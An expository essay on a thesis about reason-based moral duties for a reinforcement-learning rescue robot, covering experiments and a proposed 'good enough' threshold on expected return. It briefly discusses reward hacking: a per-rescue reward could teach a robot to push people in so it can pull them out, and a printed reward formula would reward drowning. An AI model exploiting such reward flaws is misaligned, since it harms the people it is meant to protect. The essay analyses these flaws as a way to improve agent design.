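# When an artificial agent has fulfilled a moral duty "well enough": thresholds on expected return and approximate fulfilment

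## What does it mean for a learning agent to fulfil a duty?

Machine ethics studies how to build artificial agents that behave ethically. Many such agents, including delivery robots and self-driving cars, learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more reward. But a duty such as "Rescue the person in the water" contains neither a numerical reward nor a list of movements. Anyone who wants a learning agent to fulfil duties therefore has to specify which of its movements count as fulfilment, and in which situations.

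In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University, 2025), Dargasz built an agent that works out its duties from reasons and then acts on them. As a possible extension, Dargasz suggested that an action might count as fulfilling a duty "well enough" once its expected return passes a threshold.

### The bridge

The running example in this work is a small grid world, which *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a drastically simplified model of a real place. A narrow bridge crosses a river between a northern and a southern shore. A robot starts in the north and has to deliver a package in the south. At each step it can move one field in any of four directions, stand idle, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water field. People wander about the map, and some fall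 into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot helps. If the robot steps onto a bridge field where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the river.

Most situations in this world are easy to judge. If someone is in the water, the robot should abandon its delivery and go to help. If someone is on the bridge, it should wait until they have crossed. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the robot's way. The robot can hurry across and push the bystander in, or wait and perhaps arrive too late.

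Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma only in the weak sense that two moral requirements clash, and they leave open whether one of the options is the right one. They want the robot to take an action that good reasons support. Dargasz notes that intuitions about the case depend on details such as how likely the push is, how badly it would hurt the bystander, and whether waiting would still leave time for a rescue.

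### Learning from reward

For a reinforcement learner, the grid is a set of *states*. A state describes the world at one moment: where the robot is, where the people are and, in one version, how long each person in the water can stay afloat. Dargasz hid that last item in the experiments, so the robot did not know how much time anyone had left. An *action* is one of the robot's moves. After each action the world enters a new state, possibly with some element of chance, and the robot receives a *reward*. For the delivery task the reward is 1 on arrival at the destination and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

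The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the robot collects over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue policies with γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on the fifth step then adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return, while the same reward on the tenth step adds only about 0.39. Discounting therefore favours reaching the same reward sooner.

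The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. For example, suppose a rescue earns a reward of 1, and the robot can complete it on the fifth step if it sets off now, or on the sixth if it first waits a step. If the person is certain to stay afloat, setting off has an action value of 0.66 and waiting has one of 0.59. If there is a one in five chance that the delay is fatal, the value of waiting drops to 0.47.

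A new robot starts without any of these values. It estimates them by trial and error and stores the estimates in a neural network. After training, its policy picks the action with the highest estimate in the current state. This policy approximates an optimal one, which would achieve the highest possible expected return from every state.

One could build duties into this scheme by adding a reward of −1 for pushing someone in and +1 for a rescue to the reward for the delivery. In the dilemma, the robot's choice would then follow from the sizes of the rewards and the probabilities involved, without anyone having stated which duty comes first. Dargasz wanted the order of duties to be explicit, and so gave the agent a separate component that reasons about duties.

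### From facts to duties

That component rests on a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty, who set it out in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and later in a book of the same title. Its basic unit is the default rule, a rule that leads from a fact to a conclusion unless something stronger stands in the way. The robot's *reason theory* is a set of such rules together with a ranking of them. For the bridge world Baum and colleagues use two rules, given here with the wording of the duties that Dargasz later adopted:

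- The pushing rule: if someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off it.
- The rescue rule: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

In their example the rescue rule ranks higher, and Dargasz taught the agent the same order in the experiments. The logic allows either order. The ranking stays the same whatever the odds in a particular situation, though Horty's logic also allows rankings that vary with context. Each rule yields a *pro tanto* duty, which holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

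At every step the agent receives the morally relevant facts of the current state. It adds a note of any duties that it cannot fulfil together at that moment. Then it tests candidate sets of rules, using three definitions:

- A rule is *triggered* if its condition holds.
- A rule is *conflicted*, relative to a candidate set, if the duties that follow from the set are incompatible with the rule's own duty.
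- A rule is *defeated* if a triggered rule of higher rank leads to an incompatible duty.

A rule *binds* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A candidate set passes the test if it contains exactly the rules that bind relative to it. Horty calls such a set a "proper scenario".

In the dilemma with the rescue rule ranked higher, both facts hold, so both rules are triggered, and the agent has noted that it cannot fulfil both duties. The set containing only the rescue rule passes, because relative to it the pushing rule is both conflicted and defeated, so only the rescue rule binds. The set containing only the pushing rule fails because the higher-ranked rescue rule defeats the pushing rule. The set containing both rules fails because their duties contradict each other. The empty set fails because the rescue rule binds relative to it but is not in it. Only the first set passes,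 so the robot's duty is to rescue.

The same test settles the other situations:

| Facts | Can the robot fulfil both duties now? | Ranking | Sets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the bridge | Only one duty arises | Any | Pushing rule |
| Someone drowning | Only one duty arises | Any | Rescue rule |
| Both | Yes | Any | Both rules together |
| Both | No | Rescue rule higher | Rescue rule |
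| Both | No | None learned yet | Pushing rule alone; rescue rule alone |

In the last row two sets pass, and the agent picks one at random. Dargasz defends the random choice with the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose. The agent's overall duty in such a case is a disjunction, which it meets by fulfilling all the duties in any one of the sets that pass.

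The ranking matters only in the last two rows. When the robot can fulfil both duties, both bind and no one has to decide which is weightier. Whether the ranking is needed therefore depends on the note about incompatible duties, which the agent cannot write without a definition of what fulfilling each duty involves.

### From duties to actions

Baum and colleagues supply the definition by identifying each duty with a set of action sequences, namely those that would carry it out from the current state. The first steps of these sequences are the actions that *conform* to the duty now. Two duties, d₁ and d₂, conflict in a state s when no action conforms to both:

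Conform(d₁, s) ∩ Conform(d₂, s) = ∅

Their paper assumes that the conforming actions are known in advance for every duty and state, and leaves the problem of having the agent learn them to later work. Dargasz took up that problem and divided duties into two kinds, each with its own way of finding the conforming actions.

A *moral constraint* is a duty not to do something, such as pushing a person off a bridge. It usually leaves the robot many permissible actions, since any action that is sufficiently unlikely to break the constraint conforms to it. To estimate the risk, Dargasz trained an adversarial network to find the action most likely to push someone into the water. The robot discards an action if the network's estimate for it exceeds 0.8, then continues its delivery by choosing the best remaining action. Research on safe reinforcement learning calls this kind of filter a *shield*. The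 prototype is crude because it assumes that at most one action in any state could break the constraint, and it looks only one step ahead. The robot may therefore walk right up to a person on the bridge, provided that its next step does not push them in.

A *moral goal* is a duty to bring something about, such as a rescue, and the definition of conformity is far stricter here. Dargasz finds it plausible that the robot owes the drowning person its best effort, since an earlier rescue is morally preferable to a later one, and so treats the duty as an optimisation problem. A separate network learns a rescue policy, and in each state only the action that this policy picks conforms to the duty. Whenever a moral goal binds, the rescue policy takes over from the delivery policy. Dargasz proves that the robot does not breach any other duty that binds at that moment by following the rescue policy.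 If the rescue action failed to conform to one of those duties, the two duties would conflict, and a set containing both rules could not have passed the test.

"Best effort" in this definition means the best that training has produced, so the quality of the rescue policy depends on the reward used to train it. Dargasz rewards the robot when the last person in the water is safe, rather than for each rescue, because rewarding each rescue could teach it to push people in so that it can pull them out again. However, the formula as printed grants the reward whenever someone was in the water a moment ago and nobody is now. Because the simulation removes drowned people from the map, the formula also rewards the robot when the last person drowns, although the accompanying text makes clear that only rescues should count. Errors like this are easy to make, and they mean that a high return may not show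 that the duty was fulfilled.

Rescue needs its own treatment because it requires the robot to switch from one task to another, which is more than keeping within limits on the task it already has. Dargasz gives this reason for calling it debatable to read "Let no one drown" as a constraint, after writing it down as one earlier in the thesis. The difference is clearer if we suppose that people who fall in cannot get out by themselves but never drown. The robot still ought to pull them out at some point, but no finite wait breaks this duty, because the rescue could always come later. A filter that only blocks violations would therefore let the robot wait forever. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something good will eventually happen a *liveness property*. A *safety property* is a guarantee that something bad will never happen, and any breach of it shows up after finitely many steps.

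Dargasz works through a case in which the robot stands right next to a person on the bridge while someone else is drowning. The robot has learned both rules but no ranking between them. Five actions conform to the constraint: left, right, up, pull out and idle. Only "down", which leads straight into the person on the bridge, conforms to the goal. No action conforms to both, so the duties conflict, two sets of rules pass the test, and the robot picks one at random. If it picks the pushing rule, the shield removes "down" and the robot moves left, because that serves the delivery best.

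The agent then receives feedback from a *moral judge*, the person, group or program that teaches it its reasons and their ranking. A judge who puts rescue first replies with a duty and a reason: the robot should have gone to the rescue, because someone was drowning. If the agent has no rule linking that reason to that duty, it adds one. It then ranks the rule above every rule it has just acted on. The next time the two duties conflict, the robot goes to the rescue. The agent can learn its whole reason theory this way, starting with no rules. In the experiments the judge was a program with a ready-made reason theory, but Dargasz, like Baum and colleagues, has human judges in mind, since people naturally give reasons when they criticise.

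### Satisficing

Under these definitions, an agent satisfies a constraint by reaching a threshold, but achieves a goal only by performing as well as possible. Thresholds for goals have a well-known precedent in the study of human decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon described a person selling a house who would accept any price of $15,000 or more. Simon called this threshold the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. The seller can take the first offer that reaches it, without finding the highest price anyone would pay. The aspiration level may rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Choosing an option that meets a set standard, instead of looking for the best one, is known as *satisficing*. Simon argued for it on the grounds that knowledge and computation are limited. His *Rational Decision-Making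 in Business Organizations* (1978) says that a decision maker can compute the best choice in a simplified model of the world or a good enough choice in a more realistic one. Dargasz's robot would use a threshold for a different reason. Its rescue policy already specifies the best action, and it would accept less in order to spare the person on the bridge.

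## What happens when a duty demands the best possible performance?

Dargasz built and tested the strict version of the robot, in which only the action chosen by the rescue policy fulfils the duty to rescue. This robot saved everyone who fell into the water, but sometimes pushed a bystander off the bridge on the way. A second agent, which learned from a single combined reward, saved everyone and pushed nobody.

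### The strict agent

The main test world is a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge over a river. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the southern shore until they reach a dangerous spot, where they always fall in. People in the water drown after 15 steps, and a collision on the bridge always sends the bystander into the river.

Dargasz trained the robot's three neural networks separately. The delivery and rescue networks each trained for 3,000 episodes from random starting positions, and the bridge-guarding network trained for 30,000 one-step trials. The robot then spent 100 episodes with the moral judge, a program that ranks rescue above not pushing, and by the end had learned both rules and their ranking.

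The shield blocks any action that the bridge-guarding network scores above 0.8. Since every collision in this world pushes someone in, a perfect network would score collisions at 1 and everything else at 0. The trained network came close to this in the states that Dargasz lists, where moves onto an occupied bridge field scored between 0.81 and 1.01 and all other moves scored below 0.07. A limit of 0.85 would have allowed three of the dangerous moves. The limit would matter far more if only half of all collisions pushed someone in. An accurate score for a collision would then be 0.5, and a shield with the same 0.8 limit would allow every collision.

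The robot delivered its package in all 1,000 of Dargasz's test episodes. Someone was in the water in 631 of them, and the robot carried out the rescue every time. Its duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed the bystander off the bridge in exactly those 44. It had done what the judge taught it, and Dargasz counts the test as a success.

The robot and the judge had the same ranking but differed on what a rescue involves. The judge expects the robot to take the shortest path to whoever fell in first. The rescue network is rewarded only when nobody is left in the water, and it learned to start with the nearest person. So after the robot pushes a bystander in, it pulls that person out before continuing to the one it was originally going to save.

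### The agent with one combined reward

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which adds the rewards for delivery and moral behaviour together and gives the moral reward enough weight that moral behaviour takes priority over delivery. After 30,000 training episodes, this agent also delivered its package in all 1,000 tests. Someone was in the water in 874 of the tests, and the agent rescued people in all of those. It never pushed anyone.

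Both agents were equally good at rescuing, since each succeeded whenever someone was in the water. The combined-reward agent made more rescues because it had learned where people fall in and went there to wait. The strict agent carried on with its delivery and had often finished before anyone fell.

The difference on the bridge matters more. When a bystander was in the way, the combined-reward agent waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time.

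In the earlier example of a five-step rescue, setting off at once was worth 0.66 and waiting a step was worth 0.59. If setting off at once also means pushing someone, the agent immediately loses 1 and its return falls to −0.34, so waiting is better. With these figures, waiting would be better even if the delay were certain to be fatal, because a return of 0 is still higher than −0.34. The combined reward therefore ranks not pushing above a single rescue, although nobody explicitly specified that ranking.

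The strict agent's push may not have saved any time for the person it was meant to help, because pulling the bystander out takes at least one step, which is as long as the other agent had to wait. A policy can earn the highest possible reward, or as close to it as training gets, without being the best policy for the person to whom the robot owes the duty.

### Had the agent learned only one world?

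Dargasz concedes that the combined-reward agent looks better when judged only by its results in this world, but replies that it had learned facts it could not rely on elsewhere. The drowning time was hidden but always 15 steps, so the agent could learn by trial and error that a short wait was safe. It had learned the place of the accident in the same way. Machine learning researchers call this *overfitting*, which means that a system adapts so closely to its training conditions that it does badly under others.

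Dargasz argues that the strict agent's ranking cannot overfit in this way because it comes from a judge who does not know the drowning time. The worry about new surroundings is common, and Knoks and Slavkovik list it in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) among the main problems of agents that learn morality from human feedback.

Dargasz also tested both kinds of agent in altered worlds without retraining them. In one experiment, the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge. In the other, a person who always stood on one of two bridges was moved to the other bridge. Each entry below covers 1,000 episodes.

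| World | Strict agent | Combined-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot on the shore, as in training | 536 rescues in 537 episodes with someone in the water; 17 pushes | 877 rescues in 877 such episodes; no pushes |
| Dangerous spot moved to a bridge | 99 rescues in 396 such episodes; no pushes | 61 rescues in 791 such episodes; 7 pushes |
| Person on the same bridge as in training | 1,000 deliveries; no pushes | 1,000 deliveries; no pushes |
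| Person moved to the other bridge | 1,000 deliveries; 438 pushes | 477 deliveries; 195 pushes |

The strict agent kept its ranking of duties after these changes, but it no longer fulfilled them reliably. When the dangerous spot moved, its rescue network kept steering it to the old place. When the person changed bridges, the bridge-guarding network failed to detect the danger, and the robot pushed people off 438 times without once detecting a conflict between its duties. The combined-reward agent made fewer than half as many pushes, but it reached its destination less than half the time. A sound ranking is of little use if the networks that decide which actions conform to a duty have overfitted.

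The strict agent was easier to adapt when the dangerous spot moved. Dargasz had to replace only its rescue network, which took 7,000 episodes of training, while the combined-reward agent needed a new calculation of its moral weight and another 30,000 episodes. That calculation also scales badly. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges, it exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit. The strict agent handled the larger grid, but it still pushed someone in each of the 40 episodes in which its duties conflicted.

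The overfitting argument counts against how this particular agent came to wait, but a better-informed agent might also be right to wait. An agent could learn from many worlds with different drowning times and find out when a short wait is reasonable. Dargasz suggests such a test but did not run it, because the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not work in worlds that involve chance.

### When drowning is a matter of chance

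Dargasz tested the strict agent in worlds with random events, again without retraining it. A collision now pushed the bystander into the water only half the time, and a person in the water could drown at any step. Every episode began in the dilemma, with one person drowning and another in the way.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescues in 1,000 episodes | Pushes in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
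| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

Dargasz writes that only the role of chance had changed, but the appendix lists a larger map with three bridges for these runs. The totals show that the program used in the experiments counted only real rescues, because every row would have shown about 1,000 if the program had contained the error in the printed reward formula.

When the chance of drowning was 0.3, the robot pushed a bystander in nearly half the episodes, and most of its rescues failed. It never evaluated waiting as an option, because the ranking doesn't account for the odds.

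No run shows how the robot would have done if it had waited, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the bridge clears in one step, as it did for the combined-reward agent, so the drowning person has to survive one more step. At a drowning chance of 0.1, the 761 rescues would fall to about 685, and at 0.3 the 413 would fall to about 289. Waiting would therefore mean roughly 76 fewer rescues in the first case and 124 fewer in the second. In each case, about 450 fewer people would be pushed. The true loss of rescues may be smaller, since pulling out a bystander also takes time. Dargasz does not report how many of the people the robot pushed in then drowned.

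Dargasz expects the results at 0.3 to provoke the most resentment of the ranking, which is understandable because the robot endangers one person for a rescue that will probably fail. But a high chance of drowning also makes each step of delay more dangerous, and by the estimate above, waiting leads to more deaths at 0.3 than at 0.1. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much a short delay would reduce the chance of a rescue, compared with the harm it would prevent on the bridge, and not on a low success rate alone.

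Dargasz sees an advantage in the robot's indifference to the odds. An agent that follows expected returns might switch from waiting to pushing when the chance of drowning rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a change that hardly seems to matter morally. The strict agent makes no such switch. Dargasz also considers its ranking still defensible as long as the judge does not know the odds.

If the odds reflect real conditions, however, Dargasz thinks an agent should be able to take them into account. In a real river, a judge might see that one swimmer is calm and another is struggling. Dargasz compares a ranking that ignores such differences to what critics of duty-based ethics call fanaticism, the refusal to break a moral rule even to prevent a catastrophe.

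### When the delay is harmless

The demand for the best possible rescue can also be excessive when nobody is in the way. In another of Dargasz's worlds, a person is stuck in the water but cannot drown. The robot can take the shortest path to them or a slightly longer one that passes the delivery address. The rescue network gives no weight to the package, so the robot takes the shortest path. The combined-reward agent does the same because its moral weight is high enough to put the rescue first.

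Dargasz thinks the detour would probably be acceptable. The person would spend a little longer in the water, but they are in no danger, and the robot's purpose is to deliver packages. One could disagree, since being stuck in a river is unpleasant. But a design in which only the fastest rescue fulfils the duty rules out the detour before anyone has discussed whether it is acceptable.

### A proposal without a test

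Dargasz's thesis proposes the threshold on expected return as one way to give the robot some of this flexibility, but only as future work. Dargasz did not build an agent with such a threshold, so none of the results above show how one would behave.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, including Dargasz, follows up on the thesis with a more general design. One module reasons about duties, another chooses actions, and a guard blocks forbidden ones. Their example is an AI therapist that has to weigh a patient's privacy against the risk of self-harm. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the module choosing the actions could estimate how likely an action is to be of a permitted kind, and weigh that against progress towards its goal. This would take probability into account, but as the probability of compliance instead of an expected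 return. They cite a January 2026 version of Dargasz's code as a proof of concept and say they are still developing a full implementation. They report no experiment with a fulfilment threshold, and nobody else appears to have published one.

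## How does a threshold on expected return define "well enough"?

The strict robot never considers waiting, because only the action that its rescue policy picks counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue. Dargasz's proposal loosens that definition. An action a fulfils a duty d in state s if

Q_d(s, a) > τ

The left-hand side is the action value of a, counting only the reward for this duty and assuming that the robot then follows the policy it has learned for that duty. The number τ is the *fulfilment threshold*, and each moral goal can have its own. Dargasz calls τ an "ethical hyper-parameter" because someone has to choose its value and that choice changes how the robot behaves morally.

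The proposal changes the set of actions that conform to a goal:

- Strict rule: Conform(d, s) contains the one action that the policy for d picks in s.
- Threshold rule: Conform(d, s) contains every action a for which Q_d(s, a) > τ.

The strict set always has exactly one member. The threshold set can have several members, or none.

### Waiting at the bridge

Dargasz suggests no value for τ, but the settings used in the experiments are enough for an example. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for a rescue, a rescue completed at step n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

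Suppose the robot stands on the northern shore at the entrance to the bridge. A bystander is on the first bridge field and will have moved on after one step. If the robot sets off now, it pushes the bystander in and pulls the drowning person out on the fourth step. If it waits, it completes the rescue on the fifth step. If it steps away from the entrance, it has to come back and completes the rescue on the sixth.

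| Action now | Rescue completed at step | Expected return | Fulfils rescue duty at τ = 0.7? | Fulfils rescue duty at τ = 0.6? | Obeys the pushing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, onto the bridge | 4 | 0.729 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idle | 5 | 0.656 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pull out, with nobody in reach | 5 | 0.656 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left, right or up | 6 | 0.590 | No | No | Yes |

With τ = 0.7, only "down" fulfils the duty to rescue, but it breaks the rule against pushing. The duties conflict, so the robot follows the ranking, and if it has learned to put rescue first, it pushes the bystander in. With τ = 0.6, idling fulfils both duties, so they no longer conflict, both apply, and the robot doesn't need the ranking. It waits even if the judge has taught it that rescue outweighs everything else, so explaining its behaviour by the ranking alone would be misleading.

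The outcome therefore depends on whether the threshold is above or below 0.656. The returns for going and for waiting differ by only 0.073, which is small compared with the errors of a trained network. Dargasz's bridge-guarding network gave the same event, a certain collision, scores that differed by up to 0.2. If the rescue network were equally inaccurate, its errors could determine whether the robot waits or pushes.

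The dilemma also depends on whose rescue earns the reward. The figure of 0.729 is based on the robot earning it by saving the person who was already drowning. In Dargasz's experiments the reward comes only once nobody is left in the water, so a push makes a second rescue necessary and the return for going at once falls to at most 0.656. Waiting would then score at least as well as pushing, and any threshold low enough to permit going at once would also permit waiting.

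When nothing is uncertain, a threshold amounts to a deadline. The condition 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ > τ holds up to the fourth step for τ = 0.7 and up to the fifth for τ = 0.6. The deadline also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, which Dargasz mentions as a sensible choice for the delivery task, τ = 0.6 would allow the rescue to take 51 steps. A judge therefore can't tell what a threshold of 0.6 permits without also knowing the discount factor and the size of the reward.

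Four further consequences follow from the formula. Dargasz does not draw them, and they are deductions, not experimental findings.

### Delay and risk on a single scale

Suppose the robot can choose between two crossings. One is certain to succeed and takes five steps. The other takes four steps but fails one time in ten, in which case the person drowns. The certain crossing has an expected return of 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The risky one has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.729, which is also 0.656. The returns are exactly equal, so no threshold can accept one crossing and reject the other, even though the risky crossing might kill the person and the certain one only keeps them in the river slightly longer.

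The discount factor determines how much risk of failure is equivalent to a step of delay. At 0.9, each step of delay reduces the robot's expected return by the same share as a 10% risk of losing the rescue altogether. At 0.99, a step is equivalent to a 1% risk. At 1, delay doesn't reduce the return, and the threshold becomes a minimum probability that the rescue eventually happens. Whoever sets the discount factor therefore also decides how to weigh a person's time in the water against their chance of survival. Engineers usually choose the factor for other reasons, such as making training work when the reward lies many steps ahead.

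If the river really is dangerous, discounting makes the robot count the danger twice. Suppose a person in the water has a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step. A rescue planned for step n then succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, and discounting multiplies its value by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ again. The expected return is 0.531 if the robot goes at once and 0.430 if it waits a step.

At a drowning chance of 0.11, going at once is worth 0.514 and waiting is worth 0.412. A robot with τ = 0.42 would therefore wait when the chance is 0.1 and push when it is 0.11, which brings back the sudden switch that the strict robot avoids. Any threshold that affects the robot's choices will produce a switch like this between some pair of neighbouring worlds, because expected return varies smoothly and must cross the threshold somewhere.

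### Waiting without end

If the bystander doesn't move, a robot with τ = 0.6 idles, because idling scores 0.656 and obeys the pushing rule. Nothing has changed at the next step, so idling scores 0.656 again and the robot idles again. This case can arise in the same simulation, since Dargasz ran tests with people who stand still on a bridge.

The score assumes that the robot will wait once and then follow the rescue policy, crossing the bridge and pushing the bystander in. This never happens, because the robot applies the test again at the next step and finds that it may wait. *gTLO* (2022), a method for training agents that pursue several objectives, relies on a similar assumption. Its learning rule estimates the return for each objective as if the agent will choose its next action for that objective alone.

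A lower threshold lets the robot wander as well as wait. With τ = 0.4, it may take any step that would still allow a rescue by the ninth step from now. It could walk in circles within that range indefinitely, and every step would fulfil the duty.

The robot could keep waiting even as death approaches, because in the experiments it could not see how long the person could stay afloat. A person with 15 steps left looks the same as one with 5, so the network gives waiting the same score in both cases, and the robot could pass the test at every step until the person drowns. If the robot could see the time left, its network could learn that waiting past the last safe moment is worth 0, and the robot would set off just in time.

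If the person is stuck but cannot drown, even a visible timer would not help. The strict robot handles this case because it always heads for the person. The threshold makes the goal work like a constraint, and a constraint cannot guarantee an eventual rescue.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a closely related failure in agents with ranked objectives, where each objective except the last has a threshold above which improvement stops counting. In their maze, the agent's main objective is to reach a goal, and its lesser objective is to avoid penalised tiles. A four-step route achieves both, but an established method of learning with thresholds cannot find it. The method caps every value at the threshold τ during learning. With discounting, only the final step into the goal can reach τ, so on all earlier steps the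 agent pursues the goal and ignores the tiles. Without discounting, every action reaches τ, so the agent never has to reach the goal.

The first outcome resembles the strict robot, which ignores the bystander, and the second resembles the robot that waits forever. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because the lesser objective in the earlier test was to save time, which gave the agent a reason to finish anyway. The delivery could have the same effect on the robot if the package has to go across the bridge and the way is clear. If the destination is on the near shore, the delivery gives the robot no reason to go towards the river.

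One might instead estimate the return from what the robot will actually do. Dargasz leans this way, remarking that the robot would need to learn one policy that keeps every objective above its threshold. But suppose the robot waits whenever waiting passes the test and keeps no record of earlier waits. If it is going to wait forever, waiting is worth 0 and fails, so it must set off. If it is going to set off at the next step, waiting is worth 0.656 and passes, so it waits. Each policy therefore contradicts the test that is supposed to produce it. Tercan and Prabhu note the same kind of circularity in the methods they examine, where the acceptable actions and the values depend on each other. The robot needs some memory of the delay it has already used up, and designs that carry a target forward from step to step provide it.

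### Choosing among several actions

Dargasz's proof that the rescue policy never breaches another binding duty works only if the conforming set has a single member, and it fails once the set has two. With τ = 0.6, idling fulfils both duties, so the robot finds no conflict and both rules bind. If the rest of the program stays as it is, the rescue policy then takes over and picks its top-ranked action, which is still "down". The robot then pushes the bystander in, even though it has worked out that it can fulfil both duties.

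The earlier design by Baum and colleagues avoids this. A duty may have many conforming first steps, and the robot must choose one that conforms to every duty it has accepted. In the example, it would choose between idling and a futile attempt to pull someone out.

The agent still needs a rule for that choice. *gTLO* describes one option, which is to take the action that is best for the last objective in the ranking, provided that the others stay above their thresholds. The robot's last objective would be the delivery, so on an empty bridge it could put off a rescue to deliver its package, as long as the return stayed above τ. The alternative is to take the action that is best for the rescue among those that obey the pushing rule. The robot would then set off at once on an empty bridge and wait only when someone is in the way.

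The second rule fits Dargasz's intention better. The thesis offers the threshold as a way to accept a less than optimal rescue when this avoids breaking a constraint. But the formula doesn't include that condition, so an action passes if its return is high enough, whether or not the robot has a good reason for the delay.

Larger sets also complicate the search for conflicts. Dargasz defines a conflict between two duties at a time. Under the strict rule that is enough whenever a goal is involved, because if the goal's only action obeys each of the other duties separately, it obeys them all. Under the threshold rule it is not enough. Suppose people leaving the bridge need the entrance where the robot is standing, so that the robot also has a duty to clear it. With τ = 0.6:

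| Duties | Actions that conform to all of them |
|---|---|
| Rescue, and do not push | Idle, pull out |
| Rescue, and clear the entrance | Down |
| Do not push, and clear the entrance | Left, right, up |
| All three | None |

Every pair of duties is compatible, so a robot that checks only pairs accepts all three, although no action fulfils them all.

Baum and colleagues check every combination of duties, so their robot would notice the problem but have trouble resolving it. In the logic they take from Horty, a higher-ranked rule defeats a lower one only if its duty alone rules out the other's. Here it takes two duties to exclude the third, so the ranking has no effect. Three sets of rules pass the test, each containing two of the duties, and the robot picks one at random. On average it drops the rescue one time in three, even when the judge has ranked rescue first. Further feedback would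 not help, because it would only repeat a ranking the robot already has.

### When no action is good enough

A drowning person may be too far away for any action to meet the threshold. If the quickest possible rescue takes six steps, its expected return is 0.590, so with τ = 0.6 no action fulfils the duty. The same happens at a distance of four steps if the chance of drowning is 0.1 per step, because going at once then has an expected return of only 0.531.

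The robot's next action depends on how its program handles a duty that no action can fulfil. In the version by Baum and colleagues, the robot records every combination of duties that it cannot carry out, including a single duty that no action fulfils. It would record the rescue as impossible, the rescue rule would no longer bind, and the robot would continue its delivery, even if the bridge were empty and the person were certain to survive until it arrived. Dargasz's version checks only pairs of duties for conflicts, so if rescue is the only duty, the rule still binds and the robot hurries to help. The robot would then be acting well without fulfilling its duty as the formula defines it.

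A robot should not give up on people because they are in greater danger, and a low threshold only makes such cases rarer. Tercan and Prabhu's way of comparing options suggests a fix. Their agent compares options by min(Q, τ), the lower of the return and the threshold, so all returns above τ count as equal, but below τ a higher return is still better. With τ = 0.6 and a drowning chance of 0.1, the robot would compare 0.531 for going with 0.430 for waiting, and go. It could then settle for any option that reaches the threshold, but when none does, it would still have to choose the best one available.

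### A fraction of the best

All these difficulties concern a fixed number. One could instead ask the robot to achieve some fraction ρ of the best return available in its situation:

Q_d(s, a) ≥ ρ × (the highest Q_d that any action has in s)

Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a journey. A traveller may want to arrive within 30 minutes, or may accept a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest one. The table applies both kinds of standard to the robot, assuming in each case that waiting delays the rescue by one step.

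| Situation | Return for going at once | Return for waiting | Passes with τ = 0.6 | Passes with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person within reach, no risk of drowning | 1 | 0.9 | Both | Both |
| Four steps away, no risk | 0.729 | 0.656 | Both | Both |
| Ten steps away, no risk | 0.387 | 0.349 | Neither | Both |
| Four steps away, 0.1 chance of drowning per step | 0.531 | 0.430 | Neither | Both |
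| Four steps away, 0.3 chance of drowning per step | 0.250 | 0.158 | Neither | Going at once |

The best action always passes a comparative test, so the robot always has a way to fulfil its duty. The test also depends on the right feature of the random worlds, namely how much a delay would reduce the chance of a rescue. The ratio of the two returns measures this because it equals 0.9 times the probability that the person survives one more step. The robot may wait when the chance of drowning is 0.1 but has to hurry when it is 0.3. The verdict still changes abruptly at a chance of about 0.111, and a step of delay still counts the same as a 10% risk.

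The philosopher Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, draws the same distinction for theories that ask people to bring about outcomes that are good enough. *Absolute-level satisficing* sets a fixed level of goodness, while *comparative satisficing* asks for an outcome reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Neither requires the best outcome when things are going badly and the agent can raise them somewhat above the fixed level. If the level is out of reach, the absolute view demands everything the agent can do, while the comparative view demands only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the level, the absolute view asks for nothing more, but the comparative view still asks for that share.

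Dargasz's threshold is absolute, like Hurka's, and the two views differ only when no available action can reach it. Hurka's agent must then do the best it can, whereas under Dargasz's formula no action fulfils the duty. Comparing actions by min(Q, τ) would make the two views agree.

Hurka rejects the comparative view for values such as pleasure and freedom from pain. If someone is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without giving anything up, the comparative view lets you relieve only part of it, or help only some of the people who are suffering. Similarly, with ρ = 0.8 and two equally fast crossings, one certain to succeed and one with a 15% chance of failure, the robot may take the riskier one for no reason. If it received a reward for each person rescued and could save five people at the same moment, it might save only four. Dargasz's reward happens to prevent that, because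 the robot gets no reward until no one is left in the water.

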